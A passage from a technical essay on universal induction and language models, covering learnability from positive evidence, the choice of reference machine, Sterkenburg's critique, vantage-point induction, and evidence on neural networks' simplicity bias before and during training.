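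The learner could also make the opposite mistake and give some acceptable sentences far too little probability. It never gives them zero, because dominance ensures that $M$ assigns a positive probability to everything $\mu$ can produce. Chater and Vitányi prove that the expected number of words whose probability the learner underestimates by a factor of $f$ or more is at most $K(\mu)/\log_2(f/e)$, for any $f$ greater than $e \approx 2.72$. For a factor of 1,000, this bound is about $K(\mu)/8.5$.

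They also show that as the learner reads more, the ratio between its probability for a given continuation and the speakers' probability tends to 1, provided the speakers' probability never falls below some fixed positive level. A learner that talks by sampling from its own predictions would therefore eventually sound like those speakers.

None of this contradicts Gold's theorem, which is about learners that must succeed even on sequences designed to mislead them. In one such sequence, "goed" is a legitimate past tense of "go" but first appears after a billion uses of "went". Chater and Vitányi measure average performance on text from a computable source, so the long absence of "goed" counts as evidence against it. They also drop Gold's demand that the learner find the exact set of grammatical sentences, so their learner can be wrong about infinitely many sentences as long as people are very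 unlikely to say them.

They note that the learner makes predictions no computer can calculate, has unlimited text, and never encounters an ungrammatical sentence. The results show that the text contains enough information, which refutes the claim that learning from correct sentences is logically impossible, but they leave open whether children can extract that information and how much text they would need. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, add that the learner need not recover the grammar that generated the language, although its predictions come arbitrarily close to capturing the language's structure.

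Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) had earlier made a stronger claim in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, that an algorithm could eventually identify the exact distribution behind any computable source of independent sentences. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) proved in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* that no such algorithm exists, even for coins. It is easy to estimate a coin's bias more and more closely, but no algorithm eventually settles on the exact bias of every coin whose bias is a computable number. In *Identification of Probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater (2017) corrected the theorem, showing that it holds when the candidate distributions come from a set whose members, or whose non-members, some program can list. The set of coins with fractional biases, such as 3/4, meets this condition.

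Bienvenu and colleagues also give an example of why data may not identify its source. Imagine two sources, the second of which tosses a coin once at the start. On heads it prints zeros forever, and on tails it imitates the first source. A typical text from the first source is also a plausible text from the second, and once the text contains anything but zeros, both sources give the same probabilities for what comes next. A learner can therefore predict the rest of the text as well as possible without knowing which source produced it.

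The 2011 paper also estimates how much text a learner needs to learn particular restrictions. Adding a restriction makes the grammar longer but saves a little code each time the construction occurs, so the learner should adopt it once the total savings exceed the added length. Hsu and colleagues applied this to 15 English constructions, using frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words and assuming that a child hears 6 million words a year. By their estimates, some restrictions would take a few years to learn. The slowest, which allows "Who do you wanna beat?" but not "Who do you wanna win?", would take 3,800 years.

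They then asked 200 native speakers to rate sentences. The easier a restriction was to learn by this measure, the more clearly people distinguished the correct form from the incorrect one, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 in two sets of sentences. Correlations with the construction's frequency alone were 0.43 and 0.38, and neither was statistically significant. This supports the description-length account, though the study covered only 15 constructions. Hsu and colleagues regard the estimates as a guide to relative difficulty rather than to actual years. Taken literally, 3,800 years is about 23 billion words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime but a small fraction of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

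### What follows a string that no one would write

Like the average log loss, all these bounds weight each context by how often $\mu$ produces it. For a string $x$ with $\mu(x)=0$, the text distribution does not define a next-token probability at all, because

$$\mu(a \mid x) = \frac{\mu(xa)}{\mu(x)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in small artificial languages. In one of them, every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. The prompt bbaab can't occur because it breaks the rule that a's come first, but adding one more a would still make the numbers equal. A model could add the a or stop at once, and the probabilities of all the strings in the language are compatible with either choice. Networks of different designs do continue such prompts differently,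 despite having similar loss on the language.

Perhaps no string has zero probability in human text, since people sometimes paste in random characters. If so, $\mu(a \mid x)$ is well defined, but that does not help a learner if people write $x$ once in $10^{30}$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, so a corpus can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Many of the missing strings are ordinary sentences, and a learner can predict what follows them from similar sentences it has seen.

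For a string that resembles nothing in the corpus, "what humans would write next" could reasonably mean what a person would type after finding the string on a page, what usually follows its last few characters, or what follows garbled text in general. All three could match the text distribution on every common prompt and still give different answers here. The claim that a model has a human-data prior therefore yields no prediction for such a prompt without an extension rule, which specifies how to apply the regularities of human text to it. Every candidate rule fits the text equally well, so in a trained model the rule has to come from the inductive bias.

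In the 2013 review, Hsu and colleagues consider the restriction to possible sentences fairly mild, because a learner only needs to interpret what somebody might say. That is reasonable for a child, but less so for a language model, whose users can type any string.

$M$ gives every finite string a positive probability, so $M(a \mid D,x)$ is defined even when $\mu$ could never have produced $x$ after $D$. In that case, the program for $\mu$ has zero weight in the average once $x$ appears, and the prediction comes entirely from other programs, such as one that imitates $\mu$ but occasionally inserts a corrupted passage. Their weights depend on their lengths and on how well they predicted the corpus and the prompt.

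This treats the prompt as evidence about the source. Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal method for cases where somebody has put the prompt there deliberately, so that it reveals nothing about how the source behaves. Each hypothesis $p_i$ in their method is a complete set of next-token probabilities for every prompt, including impossible ones. The training text determines the weights, and the prompt leaves them unchanged:

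$$p(a \mid x, D) = \sum_i w(i \mid D)\,p_i(a \mid x).$$

Suppose two hypotheses fit the training text equally well. One takes 20 bits to describe and adds an a after bbaab, while the other takes 23 bits and ends the string there. The first has eight times the weight of the second, however much text from the language the learner has read. If these are the only two hypotheses left, the probability that an a comes next is 8/9. On a reference machine that reversed the two lengths, that probability would be 1/9.

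## Whether human knowledge can be built into the reference machine

Universal induction gives shorter programs higher prior probability, so someone who wanted it to assign high probability to human text could choose a reference machine on which programs for human text are short. They could also keep an ordinary machine and condition on a lot of text first. A commenter under Wyeth's 2025 post on in-context learning asked whether these two proposals differ at all.

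The commenter pointed out that one universal machine can imitate another if given a string of bits describing it, and treated that string as background knowledge to condition on. They expected that changing the machine could also replace conditioning, but weren't sure. Someone replied that neither operation perfectly reproduces the other, and believed it provable that no change of machine can replace conditioning. The commenter thought this might be because conditioning can rule programs out, while every universal machine can run every program. They doubted that reading the internet would rule programs out, then decided that perhaps it could.

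The two operations do differ, but mainly in the direction that the reply did not single out.

### Choosing a machine means choosing weights

Let $M_U$ be the universal mixture for the reference machine $U$, and suppose that another machine $V$ can imitate $U$ after reading $c$ bits. The argument that establishes dominance then gives

$$M_V(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_U(x).$$

The same argument works with the machines swapped, though $c$ may be different. This result, the invariance theorem, means that the total log losses of two universal mixtures never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. If that number is a million, the difference over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens averages at most a ten-millionth of a bit per token.

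Sterkenburg warns that the theorem guarantees less than it seems to. For two fixed machines, the average difference per symbol vanishes as the text grows. But for any given text, one can choose two machines that disagree about its probability by as large a factor as one likes. One machine might print *Hamlet* after reading a single 1, while another needs a billion-bit program. Even with two fixed machines, the predictions never converge for some sequences.

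Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights. Let $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ be a list of all the sources that some machine can simulate from coin flips, including sources that may stop. Every program that produces output on a universal machine consists of a codeword, which tells the machine what to imitate, and a program for the imitated machine. Grouping the programs by codeword gives

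$$M_U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),$$

where $w_i$ is $2^{-\ell}$ for a codeword of $\ell$ bits. In the other direction, they start with any positive weights that add up to at most one and that a computer can approximate from below, and they build a machine that has them. To give a source a weight of 5/8, for example, the machine needs a one-bit codeword and a three-bit codeword for it, because 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8.

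*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) repaired a gap in this proof. Different machines can simulate the same source, so a machine built from a list of sources might be unable to imitate some other machines. Sterkenburg showed how to modify the list so that the machine can imitate them all. He also proved that one fixed list of sources is enough, because every universal mixture corresponds to some set of computable weights on that list.

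It follows that human knowledge can go into the reference machine in any strength. If the text distribution $\mu$ is computable, then for any whole number $k$ of at least 1,

$$M'(x) = (1-2^{-k})\,\mu(x) + 2^{-k}M(x)$$

is the universal mixture of some machine. Suppose $k$ is 1,000, and a 100-bit program generates a sequence on which $\mu$ loses one bit per symbol. After $n$ symbols, the first term is about $2^{-n}$ and the second is at least $2^{-1100}$. $M'$ can therefore go on predicting as $\mu$ does for up to about 1,100 symbols before the evidence for the short program wins. A larger $k$ makes it hold on to the expectations of human text for longer.

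The same flexibility weakens the link between universal induction and simplicity. Sterkenburg showed that the coin used to generate programs need not be fair. If it lands heads 90% of the time, a program of ten heads has probability 0.35 and a program of ten tails has probability one in ten billion, although both are ten bits long. Yet across the possible reference machines, this biased coin yields exactly the same set of universal mixtures as a fair one. He concludes that arguments linking the method to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, fail insofar as they rely on the fair coin.

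### What reading a text can change

After conditioning on a text $y$, universal induction gives a further string $x$ the probability $M(x \mid y) = M(yx)/M(y)$. The commenter was right that conditioning excludes programs, namely those whose output does not begin with $y$, but it excludes no source of later text. For any source $\nu$ that a machine can simulate, there is another that prints $y$ and then generates text as $\nu$ would. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the dominance theorem for all such sources, so this second source has positive weight before conditioning, and it keeps positive weight afterward because it predicts $y$ perfectly.

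A program that contains the whole of $y$ might seem too long to matter. But every program that survives the reading must also account for $y$, so only its additional length counts against it. To see how small this can be, let $n$ be the length of $y$, and consider programs that work as follows:

1. They state the number $n$, which takes $K(n)$ bits.
2. They run some other program until it has printed $n$ symbols.
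3. They abandon that program and start a new one.

If the instructions for doing this take $c$ bits, coin flips produce a program of this kind whose output begins with $yx$ with probability $2^{-K(n)-c}M(y)M(x)$. This is part of $M(yx)$, so dividing by $M(y)$ gives

$$M(x \mid y) \ge 2^{-K(n)-c}M(x).$$

A simple way to encode a whole number is to write it in binary, preceded by one zero for each digit after the first. Encoded this way, 10 trillion takes 87 bits. So after $M$ reads a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, its total loss on any new string is at most $87+c$ bits higher than if it had read nothing.

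The claim that a language model approximates $M$ conditioned on its training text therefore implies almost the same thing about short programs as the claim that it approximates $M$ alone. Conditioning raises the limit on $M$'s loss on the output of an $\ell$-bit program only from $\ell$ to $\ell+87+c$ bits. A model whose total loss kept growing over a long, simple, unfamiliar sequence would be evidence against both claims.

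A change of machine can also reproduce the effect of reading, with one small exception. Take the machine $U$ and delete $y$ from the start of its output. If $U$'s output conflicts with $y$, print nothing. This new machine, $U_y$, is still universal under the definition that Wood and colleagues use. For any machine $T$, $U$ can imitate a machine that prints $y$ and then behaves like $T$, and deleting $y$ leaves the output of $T$. The output of $U_y$ begins with a nonempty string $x$ with probability $M_U(yx)$, so its probability for the next symbol $a$ is

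$$\frac{M_U(yxa)}{M_U(yx)} = M_U(a \mid yx).$$

From the second symbol onwards, the new machine makes exactly the same predictions as the old one does after reading $y$. Its probabilities for the first symbol are the old machine's multiplied by $M_U(y)$, so they are in the right proportions but too small. This is because most of the new machine's programs print nothing.

Multiplying by $1/M_U(y)$ would correct them, but the representation theorem guarantees a machine only for weights that a computer can approximate from below. A computer can approximate $M_U(y)$ from below, and therefore $1/M_U(y)$ only from above. Neither Wood and colleagues nor Sterkenburg proves that some machine always matches the first symbol as well. The reply in the discussion may therefore be right that the replacement is imperfect, but this doesn't affect how one continuation compares with another.

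A training text is much less able to replace a change of machine. A description of $V$ at the start of a *program* makes $U$ behave exactly like $V$, which is what the commenter had in mind, but a training text is part of the *output*, and the inequality above limits its effect. If $\mu$ practically never produces a string, the mixture $M'$ with $k=1000$ assigns it about $2^{-1000}$ times the probability that $M$ does. If the switching instructions take 200 bits, then after 10 trillion tokens of training text, $M$ still assigns every string at least $2^{-287}$ times its original probability. A text would have to be more than $10^{100}$ symbols long to lower this factor to $2^{-1000}$.

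"Universal induction with a suitable reference machine" is therefore a much more permissive description of a language model than "universal induction that has read the training text". A reference machine can be chosen to favor human text more strongly than reading any real corpus could bring about.

### Why the description can be empty

Some authors deliberately use the freedom to choose the reference machine. Wan and Mei put a trained model's weights into it, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adapts classical guarantees about program search by replacing the universal Turing machine with a language model. Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor counts as an approximation on some machine applies whenever people may choose the machine after seeing the predictor.

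His construction works even for a very bad predictor, such as one that always assigns probability 0.99 to the next bit differing from the last, however often it is wrong. We can design a machine that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, the machine uses the remaining bits to draw a sample from this predictor. If it is 0, the machine idles for $10^{100}$ steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine.

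This machine can imitate every other machine, so its mixture is universal. The usual way to approximate such a mixture is to stop every program after a fixed number of steps. With a limit of a trillion steps, only programs that begin with 1 have printed anything, so the rescaled mixture is exactly the bad predictor. The bounded version is usually called an approximation because raising the limit would eventually recover full universal induction.

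Sterkenburg concludes that describing machine learning as moving towards this ideal is uninformative, because the description would fit whatever methods researchers had developed. He compares this to the complaint about Bayesianism that one can always invent a prior afterwards to yield a given conclusion. He allows that some researchers may have been trying to approximate universal induction, but regards that as a question about their psychology.

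He also doubts that it is useful to say that designers *should* approximate it. The theory justifies all universal mixtures equally, by their success on every computable source, so it gives a designer no reason to aim for one over another. No approximation that a computer can run succeeds on every computable source. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a particular machine or method of approximation look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Without such arguments, the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

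An advocate could add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. Sterkenburg answers that every predictor favors simplicity in some description language, because one can always give short codes to the strings to which it assigns high probability. He objects to treating one of the biases that neural networks actually have as a stand-in for *the* universal prior, but not to research into those biases.

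However, the bad predictor no longer passes once someone chooses an ordinary machine and a standard of closeness. Its loss is more than six bits per symbol on an endless run of zeros, even though a short program can print that run.

### Approximations that never come to agree

Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth (2023), who argues that defenders of universal mixtures cannot rely on both of two common replies to critics. Defenders answer the objection that the machine is arbitrary by saying that the choice hardly matters in the long run, because all universal mixtures converge to the same predictions, with probability one, if a computable source generates the data. When critics object that nobody can compute these predictions, the reply is that computers can approximate them. Neth argues that this second reply undermines the first, because the approximations need not converge.

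Universal mixtures converge because each one dominates the others, so none assigns zero probability to an event that another gives positive probability. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives some computable sequence a probability that shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, and that sequence can differ between two approximations of a universal mixture.

Suppose a program generates a random-looking sequence of bits. One approximation includes both this program and a fair coin among its hypotheses. Another is allowed fewer steps and includes only the fair coin. The first soon predicts every bit with near certainty, while the second always gives each bit a probability of 1/2. As both receive more of the sequence, their predictions for the rest of it move further apart.

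Defenders could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but they would be making an assumption about the world that universal induction was meant to avoid. They could also say that their real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is just a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical system can have an uncomputable prior. This reply is especially hard to apply to a language model, because its expectations are whatever its weights compute. The invariance theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two models with different architectures to agree on off-distribution prompts.

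Limiting computing resources might recover some of the invariance. *Proof idea*, an informal online proof sketch, conjectures that universal induction with limited time and memory depends little on which of two machines is used, as long as one can implement the other with few extra bits and enough resources to run it. The post says existing results on efficient simulation should establish this, but it does not carry out the proof. Such a condition would exclude the machine that idles for $10^{100}$ steps.

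### Induction from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a principled way to choose the machine. They ask how accessible a hypothesis is to a particular learner, rather than seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. A learner without *Hamlet* needs the full text, perhaps compressed. A learner with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and one who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They call everything a learner already has its information vantage point.

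The reference machine gets a second input tape that holds a string $q$, such as a snapshot of the web and of the learner's own files. Coin flips still supply the program, which can look things up in $q$. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$.

This largely removes the dependence on the machine for a learner that already has a better one available. An interpreter for another programming language might be a million bits long, which would be a huge handicap for a program that had to contain it. If the interpreter is somewhere in $q$, the program has to contain only its address. More data does not always help, though. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Borges's library of every possible book, where the directions to a book would be as complicated as the book itself.

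Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with an arbitrary rival. Let the string $p$ specify the rival completely, and let $\mu_p(x)$ be the probability that the rival gives to $x$. They define the information that $p$ has about $x$, for a learner that already has $q$, as

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ has access to both strings. This is the number of bits of loss on $x$ that access to $p$ would save. Writing $L$ for total log loss, the theorem states that for every $p$, $q$ and $x$,

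$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \le MI^q(p:x) - MI^p(q:x) + c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference machine.

The proof uses the fact that a learner with $p$ on its tape can run the rival with a fixed instruction, so $M^p(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. $M^q$'s excess loss over the rival is therefore at most its excess loss over $M^p$, plus a constant. Comparing $M^q$ and $M^p$ with the learner that has both $p$ and $q$ gives the two information terms. The second term can lower the bound but can raise it by at most a constant, because a program can always ignore extra information.

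Suppose $M^q$ loses 1,000 bits on some data, $M^p$ loses 900, and a learner with both strings loses 700. Then $p$ supplies 300 bits about the data that $q$ lacks, and $q$ supplies 200 that $p$ lacks. The rival can beat $M^q$ by at most 100 bits plus the constant.

The theorem holds wherever the data come from, even if an adversary chooses them. It is also more informative than a bound based on the length of the rival's description. For example, a randomized algorithm with an endless supply of stored random bits has an infinitely long description, but bits unrelated to the data give it no advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues prove separately that no short program can create information about the data, even by using randomness. A rival can win by a wide margin only if it already contains such information, as a predictor that stored next year's sports results would.

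Putting a training text $y$ on the second tape is almost the same as conditioning on it. In the earlier construction, the new program that starts after $y$ could also read what the machine has already printed, so $M(x \mid y)$ is at least $2^{-K(n)-c}M^y(x)$. Conversely, a program with access to $y$ can reproduce $M(\cdot \mid y)$ to within a factor of two if it also contains the approximate value of $M(y)$, which takes about 100 bits for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The two predictors' total losses on any later string therefore differ by at most about 100 bits plus a constant. For most purposes, universal induction relative to the training text is the version that Wyeth favored.

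### Whether this makes the claim about language models testable

Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that current AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, each from its own vantage point. For them, the relevant evidence is which functions a network favors. They don't count a large network's ability to fit almost any function, since histograms can do that too.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that in wide feedforward networks, a disproportionate share of weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Small networks can directly encode small circuits, and adding memory and repeated steps to circuits leads towards general-purpose computers. They leave open whether the preference for functions that small networks can compute extends to short programs in general, and what it implies for practical training methods.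 They also cite a result by Jacot (2026) that relates a measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is unclear whether ordinary optimizers minimize that measure.

Ebtekar and colleagues take part of their evidence about trained models from networks that learned to imitate universal induction by predicting the output of random programs. These networks also predicted new sequences well. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data alone cannot explain this success, given the no-free-lunch results, and they recommend studying whether architectures have a nearly universal bias before they see any data. All of this evidence supports a tendency towards some kinds of simplicity, which is considerably weaker than the claim that a language model predicts about as well as $M^q$.

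The theorem does not show that a language model approximates $M^q$, because it only limits how far another predictor can beat $M^q$. It allows $M^q$ to beat that predictor by any margin, so it holds for an excellent language model and also for a predictor that always predicts that the bit will change. Showing that a model approximates $M^q$ would require an upper bound on the model's excess loss over $M^q$.

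Still, the proposal makes the claim testable if people fix $q$ in advance. Let $q$ be the training text together with a standard programming language. Nobody can compute $M^q$, but any explicit program puts an upper limit on its loss. If a 200-bit program that may consult $q$ prints a sequence of 10,000 symbols, $M^q$ loses at most 200 bits on that sequence. A model that loses one bit per symbol loses 10,000 bits, so it approximates $M^q$ poorly there. One short program can therefore refute the claim for a given sequence, but no finite search can prove that a better program does not exist.

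If $q$ contains the model's own weights, Putnam's argument shows that some of these refutations need only a very short program, because the program can look up the weights in $q$. The loss of $M^q$ on the program's output is at most the program's length in bits. No language model can therefore approximate $M^q$ on all sequences when $q$ contains its weights, so any claim that one does has to specify which sequences it covers.

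They also have to set a limit on computation. If a text gives the product of two enormous primes and then the primes themselves, $M^q$ needs only a short factoring program to predict the primes, even if that program would take centuries to run. A language model's failure to match this would not be evidence about its inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that AI systems should aim for their bound at least against rivals that need far less computation than the system has. If the vantage point, the family of sequences and the limit on computation are all fixed beforehand, nobody can rescue the claim by redesigning the reference machine.

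## What networks prefer before training, and how much survives it

Researchers can measure part of a network's inductive bias without choosing a reference machine by drawing its weights at random many times and counting how often the network computes each function. A tiny network shows why the counts are uneven. It has one input $x$, which is 0 or 1, and two weights, $b$ and $w$, drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. It outputs 1 if $b+wx$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

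This network can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. Its output for $x=0$ depends on $b$, and its output for $x=1$ depends on $b+w$. Both quantities contain $b$, so they usually have the same sign. An exact calculation gives each constant function a probability of 3/8 and each of the other two 1/8. In general, random weights $\theta$ give a prior over functions:

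$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta}\,[\text{the network with weights } \theta \text{ computes } f].$$

Now suppose the training data consist of one example, in which input 0 has output 1. If we discard every weight setting that gets this example wrong, the remaining settings compute either "always 1" or "reverse the input", in the ratio three to one. The probability that input 1 also has output 1 is therefore 3/4, although the data contain no example with input 1.

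### Simple functions take up more of the weight space

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, applied this method to networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time.

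To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and applied a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. The method divides the string into words that have not occurred earlier in it, and a repetitive string needs few words. Writing $\tilde K(f)$ for the resulting complexity, the probabilities follow an upper limit of the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had introduced this approach. They also measured complexity by the number of operations in a simplified logical formula for the function, and other measures give similar results.

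How fast probability falls with complexity matters a great deal because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If probability fell only half as fast, as $2^{-K/2}$, functions of complexity 100 would together get about a trillion times as much probability as those of complexity 20.

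Mingard and colleagues found that networks with ordinary initial weights spread probability nearly equally across levels of complexity. They then weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the weights from a bell curve eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

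Both kinds of network were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the data did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts.

Changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, so this comparison does not fully isolate the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the trained networks' behavior from the prior. If a function is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, it fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples with probability about 1 in 850. They multiplied this likelihood by the prior for each level of complexity,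 and the result matched the main trends in the functions that training found for both kinds of network.

The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) reports that wider initial weights similarly reduce accuracy on images of digits and everyday objects, where the networks are too large for the full calculation. The bias towards simplicity could not be made much stronger than it normally is, so the preprint tests only the effect of weakening it. It also leaves open whether the resemblance to universal induction is superficial or deep.

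Lempel–Ziv compression detects only repetition. It assigns high complexity to the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. The experiments therefore support only a bias towards functions with repetitive outputs, which is a weaker claim than a bias towards short programs. Sterkenburg's objection to calling any one bias universal would apply even to the stronger claim.

### Language models with random weights

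Trained language models also have a preference for simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) on number sequences generated by formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it.

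The probability the models gave a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. The largest model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the smallest did. Goldblum and colleagues compare this pattern to the universal prior.

These results cannot show whether the preference came from the architecture or the text. People write 2, 4, 6, 8 far more often than they write an irregular list, so a model that only matched the text distribution would favor simple sequences. A network with a strong bias towards simplicity would also favor them, even if its training text contained few.

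Goldblum and colleagues therefore repeated the test on randomly initialized copies of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They let two arbitrary tokens stand for 0 and 1 and had each network generate one string of ten digits. A string's complexity was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 4 of the 1,024 possible strings have a complexity of 1 or 2, yet the networks generated simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones. GPT-2 with its trained weights favored simple strings even more strongly.

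The random networks had never processed any text, so their preference must come from the architecture and the distribution of initial weights. An untrained model can have this preference and still give all tokens roughly equal probabilities, because the bias concerns which tokens occur together, as it does for the shared-rate learner in the two-context example. Averaged over initializations, neither token is more likely than the other at any position.

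The control does not show how much of the trained model's preference is inherited from initialization. Because the text is full of repetition, training might have produced the same preference in a network that started without it. Testing this would require weakening the initial preference, as Mingard and colleagues did by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, and then training on the same text.

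The binary test is also easy to pass, because a network that tends to repeat its last token will generate strings that are simple by this measure, even if it cannot continue the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15. Goldblum and colleagues found that random networks can predict the next element of a string better than chance when the string is simple. But the complexity measure again counts only repetition, so the result is little evidence about rules that take several steps to compute.

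### Whether gradient descent samples from this prior

We can learn about a trained network from randomly drawn weights only if training chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to $P(f)$. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a small random batch of examples.

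In the tiny network, random sampling gives a probability of 3/4 that a network with output 1 for input 0 also has output 1 for input 1. Gradient descent gives a different result. Only $b$ affects the output for input 0, so training on that input changes only $b$. Half of the starting points already have a positive $b$, and for these the probability is 3/4. For the other half, if training stops as soon as the answer is correct, $b$ ends just above zero, the sign of $w$ decides the output for input 1, and the probability is 1/2. The overall probability is then 5/8. If training continues after the answer is correct, $b$ keeps growing and the probability approaches 1.

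Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how large such differences are in bigger networks. They trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network on the same examples, usually stopping once a copy classified them all correctly. They counted how often each complete set of test answers occurred and compared that frequency with its estimated probability under random sampling.

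The probability that SGD finds a function correlated closely with the function's probability under random sampling. This held for several architectures and variants of SGD, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. The probabilities under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the optimizer has a smaller effect.

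Their estimates rely on a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the formula does not apply to practical networks, and they sampled ordinary networks directly. They used a procedure called guess and check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, networks found this way classified 82.8% of new images correctly, while networks trained by SGD from standard initial weights reached 96.3%.

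An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found SGD and random sampling about equal. Peleg and Hein trace that result to unusually large initial weights. With those weights, the loss becomes tiny as soon as the examples are classified correctly, so SGD almost stops, and it reaches only 83.6% accuracy. They also found that making networks wider improved SGD but hardly affected random sampling, while making them deeper hurt both. They attribute the effect of width to the optimizer and the effect of depth to the architecture.

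Guess and check is practical only for very small datasets. A random guess at 32 yes-or-no labels gets them all right about once in four billion tries, and Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) reached 600 examples in ten classes by estimating how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method takes a random walk through the weight settings and penalizes a combination each time the walk visits it, which makes another visit less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties give the relative number of weight settings with each combination.

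For their basic network on images of handwritten digits, the results were as follows.

| Training images | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| **300** | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| **600** | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The gap in percentage points also shrank in most of Pakman and colleagues' other comparisons. They conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why Peleg and Hein found a large gap, while Yang and colleagues, who used more data, found random sampling about as good as SGD.

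The ratio of error rates in the table rises from 1.7 to 2.2, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew with more data. On images of clothing, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore unclear whether the two methods' error rates would converge on a very large dataset. Every weight in these networks was either 1 or −1, and Pakman and colleagues do not present the networks as models of large-scale training.

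Mathematical results don't settle the matter for real networks either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which a network only multiplies matrices. It proves that when such a network is wide relative to its depth, the weight settings that generalize well do not make up most of those that fit the data, so good generalization requires gradient descent.

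Scherlis and Belrose (2025) argue in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that training favors regions of low loss in proportion to their volume, though it need not sample fairly within each region. They think the stronger claim, that training real networks samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. As the weaker claim suggests, they found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized well.

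Mingard and colleagues replied in 2025 by separating two questions: why large networks generalize at all, and why some generalize better than others. They apply their prior only to the first question and accept that SGD may add useful biases. Peleg and Hein's figures are compatible with this division. A uniform choice among all functions that fit would give 50% accuracy, random weights give 82.8%, and SGD gives 96.3%.

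The architecture therefore already has a strong bias before training, but a trained network's bias cannot be inferred directly from random weights. The difference between the two is also harder to estimate for language models, because these experiments consider only networks that classify every training example correctly. A language model cannot predict every token of its training text with certainty, and it often sees each passage only a few times.

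### From the volume of weights to the length of programs

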